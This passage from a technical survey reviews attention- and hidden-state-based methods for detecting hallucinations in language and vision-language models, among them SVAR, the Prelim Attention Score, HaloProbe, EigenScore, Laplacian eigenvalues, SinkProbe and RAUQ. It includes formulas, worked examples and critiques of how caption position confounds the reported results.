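LUMINA beats ReDeEP in six of the seven comparisons, by a wide margin on HalluRAG. Its lead over entropy varies more and nearly disappears on HalluRAG with Llama-2-7B. The entropy results also cast doubt on a baseline in the ReDeEP paper, where Sun and colleagues report 0.591 for entropy on RAGTruth. Their entropy figures for the 7B and 13B models match to four decimal places on both datasets, as do their figures for two other scores based on token probabilities. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake. In the rerun by Yeh and colleagues, entropy comes within 0.05 of ReDeEP on all four models on RAGTruth and beats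 it on all three on HalluRAG.

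## Attention to image tokens as a signal of invented objects

When a vision-language model writes about a picture, the picture serves as the source document. If a caption mentions a fork and the photograph has none, the fork is a contextual hallucination of the kind researchers call an object hallucination. As with the lookback ratio, a detector can check how much attention the model gives the picture when it names an object.

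### From a picture to labelled objects

A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A connector network then converts these into image tokens, which are vectors that the language model can process as if they were words. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the open model LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 image tokens per picture and MiniGPT-4 receives 32. The instruction comes after the image tokens, and the caption comes last.

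Most studies label captions with CHAIR, a measure from 2018. It searches a caption for the names of objects that human annotators looked for in the photographs, such as the 80 categories of the COCO dataset. A named object counts as hallucinated if the annotators did not mark it in that photograph. CHAIR reports two rates:

$$C_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad C_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

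For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Jiang and colleagues found a $C_I$ of 15.6% and a $C_S$ of 53.0%. Newer models do better; *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.0% and 24.8% for Qwen3-VL. CHAIR only matches words, so some of its labels are wrong. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) excludes "orange" from its main results because CHAIR counted the colour as the fruit.

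POPE, a 2023 benchmark, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" instead of captions. A "yes" about an absent object is a hallucination.

### The summed visual attention ratio

Jiang and colleagues define a head's visual attention ratio as the total weight it gives to all the image tokens. They average this over the $H$ heads of each layer and add up the averages for layers 5 to 18:

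$$\text{SVAR} = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{i \in \text{image}} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}$$

If the heads in each of these 14 layers put 0.3 of their attention on the image tokens on average, the sum would be 4.2. A low sum suggests that the object is invented.

The choice of layers comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0. When this model names a real object, it attends strongly to the image throughout layers 5 to 26. Jiang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens to find the most likely word for each patch's hidden state. The words fitted the patches in layers 19 to 26 but mostly did not in layers 5 to 18. The researchers infer that the model collects visual information in the earlier layers and interprets it in the later ones. They also saw the clearest difference between real and invented objects in layers 5 to 18. In a street scene,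 for example, the model attended to the image more for "bus" and "car" than for the invented "people" and "fire hydrant".

The sum reached an AUROC of about 0.74 on 4,397 real and 1,842 invented objects in captions of 2,000 COCO photographs. That was roughly 0.09 higher than internal confidence, which measures how strongly any image token's hidden state predicts the object's name. A small neural network that received every head's ratio separately reached 0.902.

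However, the results from this network give little reason to single out layers 5 to 18. The network scored 0.896 with only the first five layers and 0.903 with all 32. The large gain came from keeping the heads separate.

### Attention to the caption so far

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, look at the words the model has already written, which they call the prelim. A head divides its attention among four groups of tokens, so the shares satisfy

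$$s_{\text{start}} + s_{\text{image}} + s_{\text{instruction}} + s_{\text{prelim}} = 1$$

where "start" is the token that opens every sequence. The Prelim Attention Score is $s_{\text{prelim}}$, averaged over the heads of one layer, and a high score suggests a hallucination. The reasoning is that a model that has written "a plate, a knife and a" may add "fork" out of habit, without using the picture.

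Hoang-Xuan and colleagues express this as mutual information, the amount the picture $v$ reveals about the next word $Y$ once the instruction and the caption so far are known:

$$I(v; Y) = H(Y \mid \text{text}) - H(Y \mid \text{text}, v)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If "fork" and "spoon" each have a probability of 0.5 without the picture, the entropy is 0.69 in natural-log units. If the picture raises the probability of "fork" to 0.95, the entropy falls to 0.20, a reduction of about 0.5. If the picture leaves the probabilities unchanged, the reduction is zero.

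The model never computes a prediction without a picture, so the method approximates one by averaging the model's predictions over a fixed set of other photographs, one for each kind of object. On COCO this takes 80 extra runs. Across three models and two datasets, the entropy difference had an average AUROC of 0.745, and a version that compares the object's score before the conversion to probabilities averaged 0.822. The entropy difference misses some uses of the picture. If a photograph changes a confident "fork" into an equally confident "spoon", the entropy stays the same even though the picture determined the word.

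The Prelim Attention Score needs no extra runs and averaged 0.850, compared with 0.803 for the summed visual ratio. However, the visual ratio scored higher on MiniGPT-4's COCO captions, with 0.880 compared with 0.856.

Two details make the proposed mechanism less convincing. The score worked best in the first layer, where no token has yet received information from any other. The attention weights there depend only on each token's starting vector and position, so they are weak evidence that the model has stopped using the image. In that layer, all four shares also detected hallucinations about equally well on LLaVA-1.5-7B: 0.842 for the prelim, 0.841 for the image, 0.839 for the instruction and 0.831 for the start token. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute the instruction share's success to its correlation with the other shares, since all four must sum to 1. Alternatively, all four may track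 the length of the caption so far.

### Position as a rival explanation

If a head ignores content and gives every token the same weight, its attention shares depend only on the number of tokens. With 576 image tokens, 20 instruction tokens and one start token, its prelim share rises from 10/607 (0.016) after ten caption tokens to 90/687 (0.131) after 90, while the image's share falls from 0.95 to 0.84. Either share would sort the objects in a caption by position but contain no information about the picture.

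Sorting by position is useful because invented objects tend to come late. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2024) cites earlier evidence of this and lists position, object frequency and low attention to the image as possible factors in hallucination. Chen and colleagues suggest that models describe large, obvious objects first and small, ambiguous ones later.

Chen and colleagues tested position alone as a detector on captions of 5,000 COCO photographs. In the table, "relative position" is an object's position divided by the caption's length, and "entropy" is the uncertainty of the model's prediction, a measure of output confidence. All figures are AUROCs.

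| Model | Visual ratio | Prelim score | Position | Relative position | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.847 | 0.734 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.736 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.685 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.658 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.673 |

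On the three older models, token position works about as well as attention. On the three newer ones, the visual ratio scores 0.04 to 0.05 higher than token position. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because Chen and colleagues searched for the best layers for each model, while token position requires no tuning.

Chen and colleagues also edited the captions to test whether the attention scores depend on position, since similar accuracy does not prove that they do. For objects in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the preceding sentences and recomputed the scores. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with generic text, which removes the meaning but keeps the object in about the same position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, deletion lowered the hallucination scores. From the comparison between the two versions, they attribute 93% of the drop in the visual-ratio score and 98%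 of the drop in the prelim score to position.

The next test gave the model a blank grey image with the original caption. A detector that depends on the picture should fail here, and detection based on output confidence fell to chance or below. The two attention scores kept nearly all their accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-13B, though some detectors on other models responded to both position and the image. In another test, the prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first. Hallucinations then came earlier in the caption, and the accuracy of both attention scores fell to near chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

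Combining detectors gave a similar result. Chen and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score 0.23, the share of objects that were hallucinated. Position alone scored 0.51. Adding both attention scores raised this only to 0.53, but adding detectors that compare hidden states, internal confidence and output confidence raised it to 0.71. At least for the older models, the summed scores seem to be largely an indirect measure of position.

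### Individual heads at equal positions

Zohrabi and colleagues compared real and invented objects at the same position in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They averaged attention over layers 5 to 18, counting only the 20 image patches with the most attention. At most positions, invented objects received as much attention as real ones or more. But averaged over all positions, real objects received more. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

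To see how this can happen, suppose that early in a caption the average share of attention on the image is 0.50 for real objects and 0.52 for invented ones, and that late in the caption it is 0.30 and 0.32. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of invented ones come early, the pooled averages are 0.46 for real objects and 0.36 for invented ones.

Repetition has a similar effect. Captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones, and a first mention draws more attention to the image than a later one. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions, the gap in attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

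Their detector, HaloProbe, keeps all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B separate. For each head it takes the average attention to the top 20 patches and how evenly the head spreads it, both when the model writes the object and one step later. A small neural network $f$ reads these 4,096 numbers together with a few others, including measures of output confidence. It trains on data in which real and invented objects are equally common at each position and repetition count, so neither can serve as a shortcut. A second network, $g$, estimates from position and repetition alone how likely the object is to be real. The two estimates combine by Bayes' rule:

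$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If $f$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 0.9, the result is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93.

The full detector reached an AUROC of 0.935. Replacing the attention inputs with noise reduced it to 0.828, close to the 0.817 that position and repetition achieve without any internal signals. In the most relevant test, on data balanced by position, $f$ scored 0.877, compared with 0.923 on ordinary captions. Separate heads therefore contain a good deal of information that position cannot explain. Replacing output confidence, another input, with noise lowered the full detector's AUROC by only 0.006.

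Part of the remaining signal could come from the object's identity. By the second step, the object's name is in the text and affects the attention weights, so a classifier could learn that forks or chairs in captions are often invented. Zohrabi and colleagues control for position and repetition, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues match real and invented objects by how common their category is.

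The correction also does not remove all dependence on position. Zohrabi and colleagues built a difficult test from invented objects near the start of captions and real ones near the end. HaloProbe classified 62.3% of these objects correctly, compared with 52.7% for a version with ordinary training.

Correcting LLaVA-1.5's answers with HaloProbe raised accuracy on POPE from 86.8% to 90.7% for COCO images. Each POPE answer is a single "yes" or "no", so caption position cannot help the detector. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because the detector learned from labelled examples and had access to output confidence.

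### Deciding when to intervene

A detector can also trigger a correction while the model is writing. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, apply this to contrastive decoding, a method that runs the model a second time on a distorted input, such as a degraded picture. Words that score well even with the distorted input probably owe little to the picture, so the method lowers their scores:

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{distorted}}$$

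Here $z$ is a word's score before it is converted to a probability, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The method can also spoil correct captions when it is used at every step.

HALMES tries to detect an invented object before the model names it. For each token leading up to the object, it records every head's visual attention ratio and four averages over the whole model: attention to the prompt, attention to the caption so far, the ratio of caption attention to image attention, and how widely attention is spread. A small neural network makes the prediction from a summary of these values, with an AUROC of 0.913 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.905 on InternVL3.5-8B.

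Hu and colleagues averaged results for five contrastive decoding methods on 100 COCO photographs. Correcting at every step gave a $C_S$ of 36.4%. Using HALMES to trigger the correction lowered it to 32.4%, and the captions also covered more of the objects in the photographs. HALMES triggered the correction at about 70% of steps, but correcting a random 70% of steps gave 36.9%, which indicates that the timing matters.

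Position may account for some of this good timing. When preparing the training data, Hu and colleagues discarded every real object that came after the first invented one in a caption, because the model might already have gone wrong by then. This removes many real objects that appear late in captions, which strengthens the link between position and hallucination. A trigger that switches on late in the caption would be a useful control, but they compared against only random and periodic triggers.

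The measurements by Hu and colleagues also seem to conflict with the Prelim Attention Score, since they found lower attention to the caption so far before invented objects. However, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues add up the weights on earlier caption tokens, while Hu and colleagues average them. In the example of the head that ignores content, the total rises as the caption grows while the average falls from 1/607 to 1/687. Caption length alone could therefore produce both results. It would not explain why Hu and colleagues also found more attention to the image in the middle and deep layers for invented objects.

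### Combining heads and layers

*EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) uses the heads' outputs rather than their attention weights, and compares them with hidden states. The paper studies answers to questions about images. GPT-4o-mini labels an answer as hallucinated if the answer conflicts with a reference answer. This label covers closed-book errors as well as contextual ones, since a model may recognize a building correctly but name the wrong architect.

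The method averages each head's output over the answer and trains a separate logistic regression for every head. It does the same for the hidden states of every layer, after compressing them to fewer dimensions. It then selects up to ten detectors that work well together from the 30 best head detectors and the ten best layer detectors, and combines their scores with a final logistic regression. The table gives AUROCs on CRAG-MM, a set of 3,874 questions.

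| Detector | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.787 | 0.842 | 0.744 |
| Combined heads | 0.843 | 0.871 | 0.800 |
| Best single layer | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.818 |
| Combined layers | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.817 |
| Heads and layers | 0.849 | 0.874 | 0.818 |

Combining heads helps considerably, which suggests that different heads carry different parts of the signal. Combining layers adds almost nothing, and a plain probe on one well-chosen layer comes within 0.011 of the best result for every model. Differences this small mean little here because the test set contains only some 60 to 80 correct answers. That set holds a tenth of the questions, and the models answered about four fifths of the questions wrongly. On a second dataset, MMMU-Pro, combined layers beat combined heads for all three models.

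### Speech

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) introduces four attention metrics (AudioRatio, AudioConsistency, AudioEntropy and TextEntropy) for speech models, whose source is a recording. A logistic regression on these metrics detects hallucinations in transcripts and translations by Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B.

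On data similar to their training data, the classifiers improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 0.23 over uncertainty scores and earlier attention methods. They also worked on transcription data from other sources, where classifiers using about 100 attention heads performed better than those using the full set. However, the benefit varied between the two models, and the classifiers had to be trained separately for each task, so a detector trained on transcription can't simply be reused for translation.

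## Eigenvalue and concentration scores over attention maps and hidden states

Several detectors work without a document or a picture. They measure whether the model's answers vary between attempts, or whether its attention concentrates on a few tokens. Many of them use eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a square matrix, so papers describe two different measurements in the same terms. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states differ across several answers to one question. Other scores examine the attention maps of a single answer. Each head has one map, a table of the attention weights from each token to itself and to every earlier token.

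### EigenScore

Semantic entropy and *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) both assume that a model's answers to the same question should vary more when it hasn't learned the answer. Semantic entropy needs a second model to compare the answers' meanings, but *INSIDE* compares their hidden states instead.

Their method samples $K$ answers, normally ten, and represents each one by the hidden state of its last token in a middle layer. It then computes the covariance of every pair of these vectors, which is high when the two vectors have large and small entries in the same places. The covariances form a matrix $\Sigma$ with $K$ rows and $K$ columns, and the score is

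$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. The two forms are equal because a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.001, keeps the determinant above zero when all the answers are identical.

Suppose there are two answers and each vector has a variance of 1. If the answers mean nearly the same thing, their covariance might be 0.99, and the score is

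$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1.001^2 - 0.99^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.0219 \approx -1.91$$

If the answers have little in common and the covariance is 0.2, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1.001^2 - 0.2^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.962 \approx -0.02$$

Disagreement therefore raises the score. In the first case, the eigenvalues are 1.991 and 0.011 because the two vectors point in almost the same direction and have only small components in a second direction. In the second case, they are 1.201 and 0.801.

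Chen and colleagues give examples from LLaMA-7B. Asked which country the United States won its independence from, the model gave a mixture of "britain", "great britain" and "england". Four other scores, including one based on shared wording, wrongly flagged this as a hallucination, but EigenScore correctly indicated that the answers agreed. Asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, the model answered the Detroit Red Wings every time, although the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. A measure of disagreement cannot catch an error that the model repeats in every sample, and the EigenScore here was −2.63, the same as for another question on which the model repeated a correct answer ten times. (The printed scores match base-10 logarithms, so they aren't comparable with those in the example with two answers.)

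The researchers try to reduce such errors by changing how the model generates answers. They noticed that some entries of the hidden states in the second-to-last layer take extreme values, and that the model seemed more likely to repeat a wrong answer when there were many of them. Their method, feature clipping, limits each value to the range that contains all but the top and bottom 0.2% of recent values. It raised EigenScore's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, and from 0.759 to 0.765 on Natural Questions.

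The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-7B. Lexical similarity measures how much wording the sampled answers share, and perplexity measures output confidence from a single answer.

| Dataset | Passage supplied | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | yes | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| SQuAD | yes | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.575 |
| Natural Questions | no | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
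| TriviaQA | no | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.836 |

EigenScore clearly outperforms the other methods when the model has a passage to read, but has little or no lead when the model answers from memory. Chen and colleagues attribute the result on TriviaQA to the length of its answers, mostly one or two words, for which averaging the token probabilities already works well. EigenScore's lead in the table is also slightly inflated, because only EigenScore uses feature clipping. With clipping, lexical similarity reaches 0.766 on CoQA, which cuts EigenScore's lead there from 0.056 to 0.038.

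The main drawback is that the model first has to write ten answers, although computing the score then takes only about 0.06 seconds. Accuracy improves with more answers up to about 15, then levels off.

### The same formula on a single answer

LLM-Check, a 2024 method by Sriramanan and colleagues, avoids repeated sampling by scoring a single answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of its scores as the mean log-determinant of the covariance matrix of the answer tokens' hidden states. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) computes this score for every layer, then uses validation data to choose the best layer and a threshold. The score needs no training, but choosing the layer and threshold this way requires labelled examples.

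The formula is nearly the same as EigenScore's, but it compares tokens within a single answer, so the reasoning behind EigenScore no longer applies. Separate answers that point in different directions contradict one another, but tokens may point in different directions simply because a correct sentence uses varied words. A high score could therefore reflect either confusion or the answer's subject matter.

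### What the eigenvalues of an attention map are

LLM-Check's second score uses attention maps, and working out the eigenvalues of such a map helps explain what the score measures.

A token cannot attend to later tokens, so every entry above the map's diagonal is zero. Mathematicians call such a matrix lower triangular. An eigenvalue of a matrix $M$ is a number $\lambda$ for which $\det(M - \lambda I) = 0$. Subtracting $\lambda I$ changes only the diagonal, so $M - \lambda I$ is triangular too. Only the first entry of its first row can differ from zero. Its determinant is therefore that entry times the determinant of the smaller triangular matrix that remains after deleting the first row and the first column. Repeating the step gives

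$$\det(M - \lambda I) = (M_{0,0} - \lambda)(M_{1,1} - \lambda)(M_{2,2} - \lambda)\cdots$$

This product is zero only when $\lambda$ equals one of the diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of an attention map are therefore each token's attention weight on itself, and a detector can take them directly from the diagonal without further computation.

The log-determinant of the map is then the sum of the logarithms of these weights. For a layer with $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, LLM-Check's attention score is

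$$\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\log A^{(h)}_{i,i}$$

If three tokens have self-attention weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.2 in a head, the average logarithm of those weights is about −1.07. Raising the last weight to 0.5 raises the average to about −0.77. According to *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, a model with strong self-attention is building steadily on its previous inference, and a drop in self-attention may indicate a hallucination.

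Published results for this score vary a good deal. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.59, which is close to chance. A later paper that shares two of its authors reports 0.64 to 0.77. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the two papers report 0.532 and 0.678, and neither explains the difference.

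Training makes a much bigger difference. When Binkowski and colleagues trained a logistic regression with each head's log-determinant as a separate feature, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.532 to 0.842. As with attention to images, averaging over the heads removes most of the signal, perhaps because self-attention rises during hallucinations in some heads and falls in others.

### Laplacian eigenvalues

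Binkowski and colleagues treat an attention map as a network in which tokens are points and attention weights are the links between them. They suspect that hallucinations occur when information cannot flow freely through this network because of a bottleneck. In other fields, researchers look for bottlenecks with a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which subtracts the matrix of links from a diagonal matrix that records how strongly each point is connected:

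$$L = D - A$$

The diagonal entry $D_{i,i}$ is the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and all later tokens. For each head, the detector takes up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues of $L$. It then compresses the eigenvalues from all heads to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression on them.

On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this worked better on five of six datasets than using the eigenvalues of the attention maps themselves. AUROC rose from 0.843 to 0.889 on TriviaQA and from 0.782 to 0.830 on CoQA.

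The support for the bottleneck hypothesis is much weaker. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Binkowski and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between hallucinated and correct answers in 91% of heads for the Laplacian eigenvalues and in 80% for LLM-Check's log-determinant. But they counted each of a head's ten largest eigenvalues as a separate example. This gives the Laplacian test ten times as much data, so more heads reach significance even if the underlying differences are no larger.

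There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the eigenvalues can locate a bottleneck. Both $D$ and $A$ have only zeros above the diagonal, so $L$ is triangular and its eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries. These depend only on how much attention each token gives itself and how much it receives in total, not on which tokens it comes from. Suppose that two later tokens divide most of their attention between tokens 0 and 1. The eigenvalues are the same whether one gives them 0.7 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5 and 0.3, or both give them 0.6 and 0.2.

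### Topological divergence

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes TOHA, a method by Bazarova and colleagues that uses the links between tokens. TOHA turns each attention weight into a distance, $1 - A_{t,j}$, so that strongly linked tokens are close together. It merges all the prompt tokens into a single point, then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, with the smallest total distance. That total is the topological divergence. A large value means the answer is only weakly linked to the prompt.

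For example, let token 0 be the prompt and tokens 1 and 2 the answer. Token 1 gives the prompt a weight of 0.8, and token 2 gives 0.7 to the prompt and 0.1 to token 1. The shortest tree joins both answer tokens directly to the prompt, with a total distance of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If token 2 instead gave 0.1 to the prompt and 0.7 to token 1, the tree would run from the prompt through token 1 to token 2, and the total would still be 0.5. An answer token can therefore depend on the prompt only indirectly without raising the total, even though its low lookback ratio would be taken as a sign that it neglects the prompt.

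An answer token can be a short distance from the prompt even when the model did not use the prompt's content. If most heads give a large weight to the prompt's first token regardless of the question, every answer token will be close to the prompt through that token alone.

### Attention sinks and SinkProbe

Models do give large weights to a few tokens in this way. These tokens are the attention sinks mentioned earlier, and the most common is the special marker that opens every text. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz review work suggesting that sinks are useful to the model. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and putting most of the weight on an uninformative token keeps the head from mixing in irrelevant information.

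Their detector, SinkProbe, measures how strongly each token acts as a sink. The sink score of token $i$ is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1} A_{u,i}$$

Tokens count from zero here. The paper's version counts from one, which makes the formula divide by zero at the last token.

This average is the same quantity as $D_{i,i}$ in the Laplacian. Since the eigenvalues of the Laplacian are its diagonal entries, each of them equals

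$$L_{i,i} = D_{i,i} - A_{i,i} = s_i - A_{i,i}$$

or the token's sink score minus its self-attention. The following attention map has three tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Token | Attention received | Sink score | Self-attention | Laplacian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5 | 2.5/3 = 0.833 | 1 | −0.167 |
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.3/2 = 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
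| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2/1 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Token 0 is the sink, with by far the highest sink score, yet it has the lowest Laplacian eigenvalue. The first token's eigenvalue can never be above zero, because the token can attend only to itself and so its self-attention is always 1. The last token's eigenvalue is always zero. The identity holds for each token, but the two detectors keep only the highest values for each head, and these can belong to different tokens. The Laplacian detector will often leave out the token that SinkProbe ranks first. So although the identity shows that Laplacian eigenvalues contain sink scores, it does not establish that the older detector worked by measuring the strongest sinks.

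SinkProbe sorts the sink scores of each head, keeps the top few and trains a logistic regression on them. In tests on four open models and seven datasets, it had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations. The table gives the results for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model at 12 billion parameters. GSM8K and UMWP are math problem datasets. The figures after "±" show how much the result varied across five train-test splits.

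| Dataset | LLM-Check | Laplacian | Topological divergence | Lookback Lens | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.712 | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.841 ± 0.063 | 0.811 ± 0.036 |
| HaluEval | 0.688 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.837 ± 0.009 | 0.849 ± 0.008 |
| Natural Questions | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.782 ± 0.022 | 0.787 ± 0.026 |
| SQuAD | 0.641 | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.783 ± 0.014 | 0.790 ± 0.011 |
| TriviaQA | 0.659 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.866 ± 0.009 | 0.878 ± 0.008 |
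| TruthfulQA | 0.678 | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.804 ± 0.039 | 0.821 ± 0.052 |
| UMWP | 0.773 | 0.847 | 0.841 | 0.866 ± 0.017 | 0.876 ± 0.011 |

SinkProbe's lead is usually small. On Natural Questions it is 0.005, while the results vary by more than 0.02. All the methods used the same data splits, so SinkProbe could still lead consistently across them, but the paper does not report whether it does. SinkProbe also had a tuning advantage over Lookback Lens and topological divergence. The researchers tried nine settings for the number of sink scores to keep and reported the best result for each model and dataset. They did the same for the Laplacian detector, but the other two methods have no such setting.

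The four trained detectors in the table score within 0.04 of one another on every dataset. Lookback Lens does well even on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the model has no document and the ratio only compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer. This suggests that the four detectors mostly pick up the same information. The competing detectors are all attention-based, so the comparison cannot show whether a plain probe or output confidence would also pick up that information.

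The detectors might all be sensitive to text length. The features used by Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz are only partly independent of length, although the paper describes them as independent of it. If a head spreads its attention evenly regardless of content, the first token receives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on from successive tokens. Its sink score is then 0.61 in a text of three tokens and about 0.05 in a text of 100. The comparison does not include length alone as a detector, so it is unclear how much this matters.

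### Which sinks matter

To find out which sink scores the detector relies on, the researchers retrained it with a penalty that pushes the weights of unneeded inputs to zero. The retrained detector kept between 1% and 4% of the scores. For Llama-3.2-3B, that was 38 of 6,720 on GSM8K and 204 on Natural Questions. The scores it kept came from many layers, mainly the middle and final ones. A few inputs are evidently enough, but the discarded ones may carry the same signal, because this kind of penalty tends to keep one of several strongly correlated inputs and drop the rest. Another method of measuring importance spread it over a broader set of inputs.

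The top sink of each head was almost always in the prompt, while the third and later ones were often in the answer, especially on GSM8K. Most of the top sinks were special markers, spaces and punctuation. Accuracy rose noticeably as the number of sinks used per head increased from two to five and changed little after that, so the less extreme sinks seem to add information that the opening marker cannot.

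The earlier objection that attention weight is not the same as information applies strongly to sinks, which typically have short value vectors and so contribute little despite their large weights. A sink with a long value vector, however, makes much the same large contribution to every token that attends to it, which could crowd out information from the question.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz argue that SinkProbe relies mainly on sinks with this stronger effect. For the tokens that mattered most to the detector, they measured the length of the attention output, which is the sum of all these contributions, and compared hallucinated with correct answers at each layer of Llama-3.2-3B. On both GSM8K and Natural Questions, the difference in length and the detector's weights both peaked in the middle layers. This match is suggestive, but the two curves diverge in some layers. The researchers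 acknowledge that sink scores are a correlational signal and do not establish that sinks cause hallucinations. They propose testing this by removing heads or otherwise interfering with how sinks form.

### Uncertainty-aware heads

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) look at a single entry in each row of the map, the weight each token gives to the one just before it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 gave the previous token a fairly high weight throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. The researchers suggest that a model making something up relies less on the immediate context and more on general expectations of what tends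 to come next.

Most heads show no such drop. The method therefore selects, without labels, the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the previous token over the whole answer. Averaging all the heads in a layer nearly removed the difference between correct and incorrect answers, and attention to tokens further back than the previous two showed almost no difference.

RAUQ, the score that Hajji and colleagues later adapted, uses the attention weights from the selected heads. Its formula carries uncertainty about one word over to the next, which helps when a model generates an uncertain word and then assigns high probability to the words that follow. RAUQ adds about 0.3% to the time needed to generate an answer, while semantic entropy adds about 450%.

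An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B measured how much attention contributes, using the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio is how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when a system discards those it is least sure of. A value of 0 means the score does no better than discarding answers at random. Averaged over 12 datasets, LLM-Check's attention score reached 0.069. Leaving out the prompt's tokens raised this to 0.101, and selecting attention heads raised it to 0.144. The full method, which adds token probabilities and carries confidence forward, reached 0.413.

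Attention on its own is thus a weak signal, and most of the accuracy depends on combining it with output confidence. It does seem to contribute, since removing it from the formula often made the results substantially worse. For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, leaving a weight of only 0.1 for the part of the formula that contains attention. They also replaced the attention weights with a different measure of how much one token influences another, and accuracy fell by only 0.4% on average, so other measures of influence seem able to replace attention weights.

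Like EigenScore, RAUQ can miss errors that a model makes confidently. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most of the errors that RAUQ rated as confident were popular false beliefs.

### Attention divergence

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far a head's attention is from being spread evenly. For a token that can attend to $T$ positions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even spread is

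$$D = \sum_{j} A_{t,j}\,\log\frac{A_{t,j}}{1/T} = \log T - H(A_t)$$

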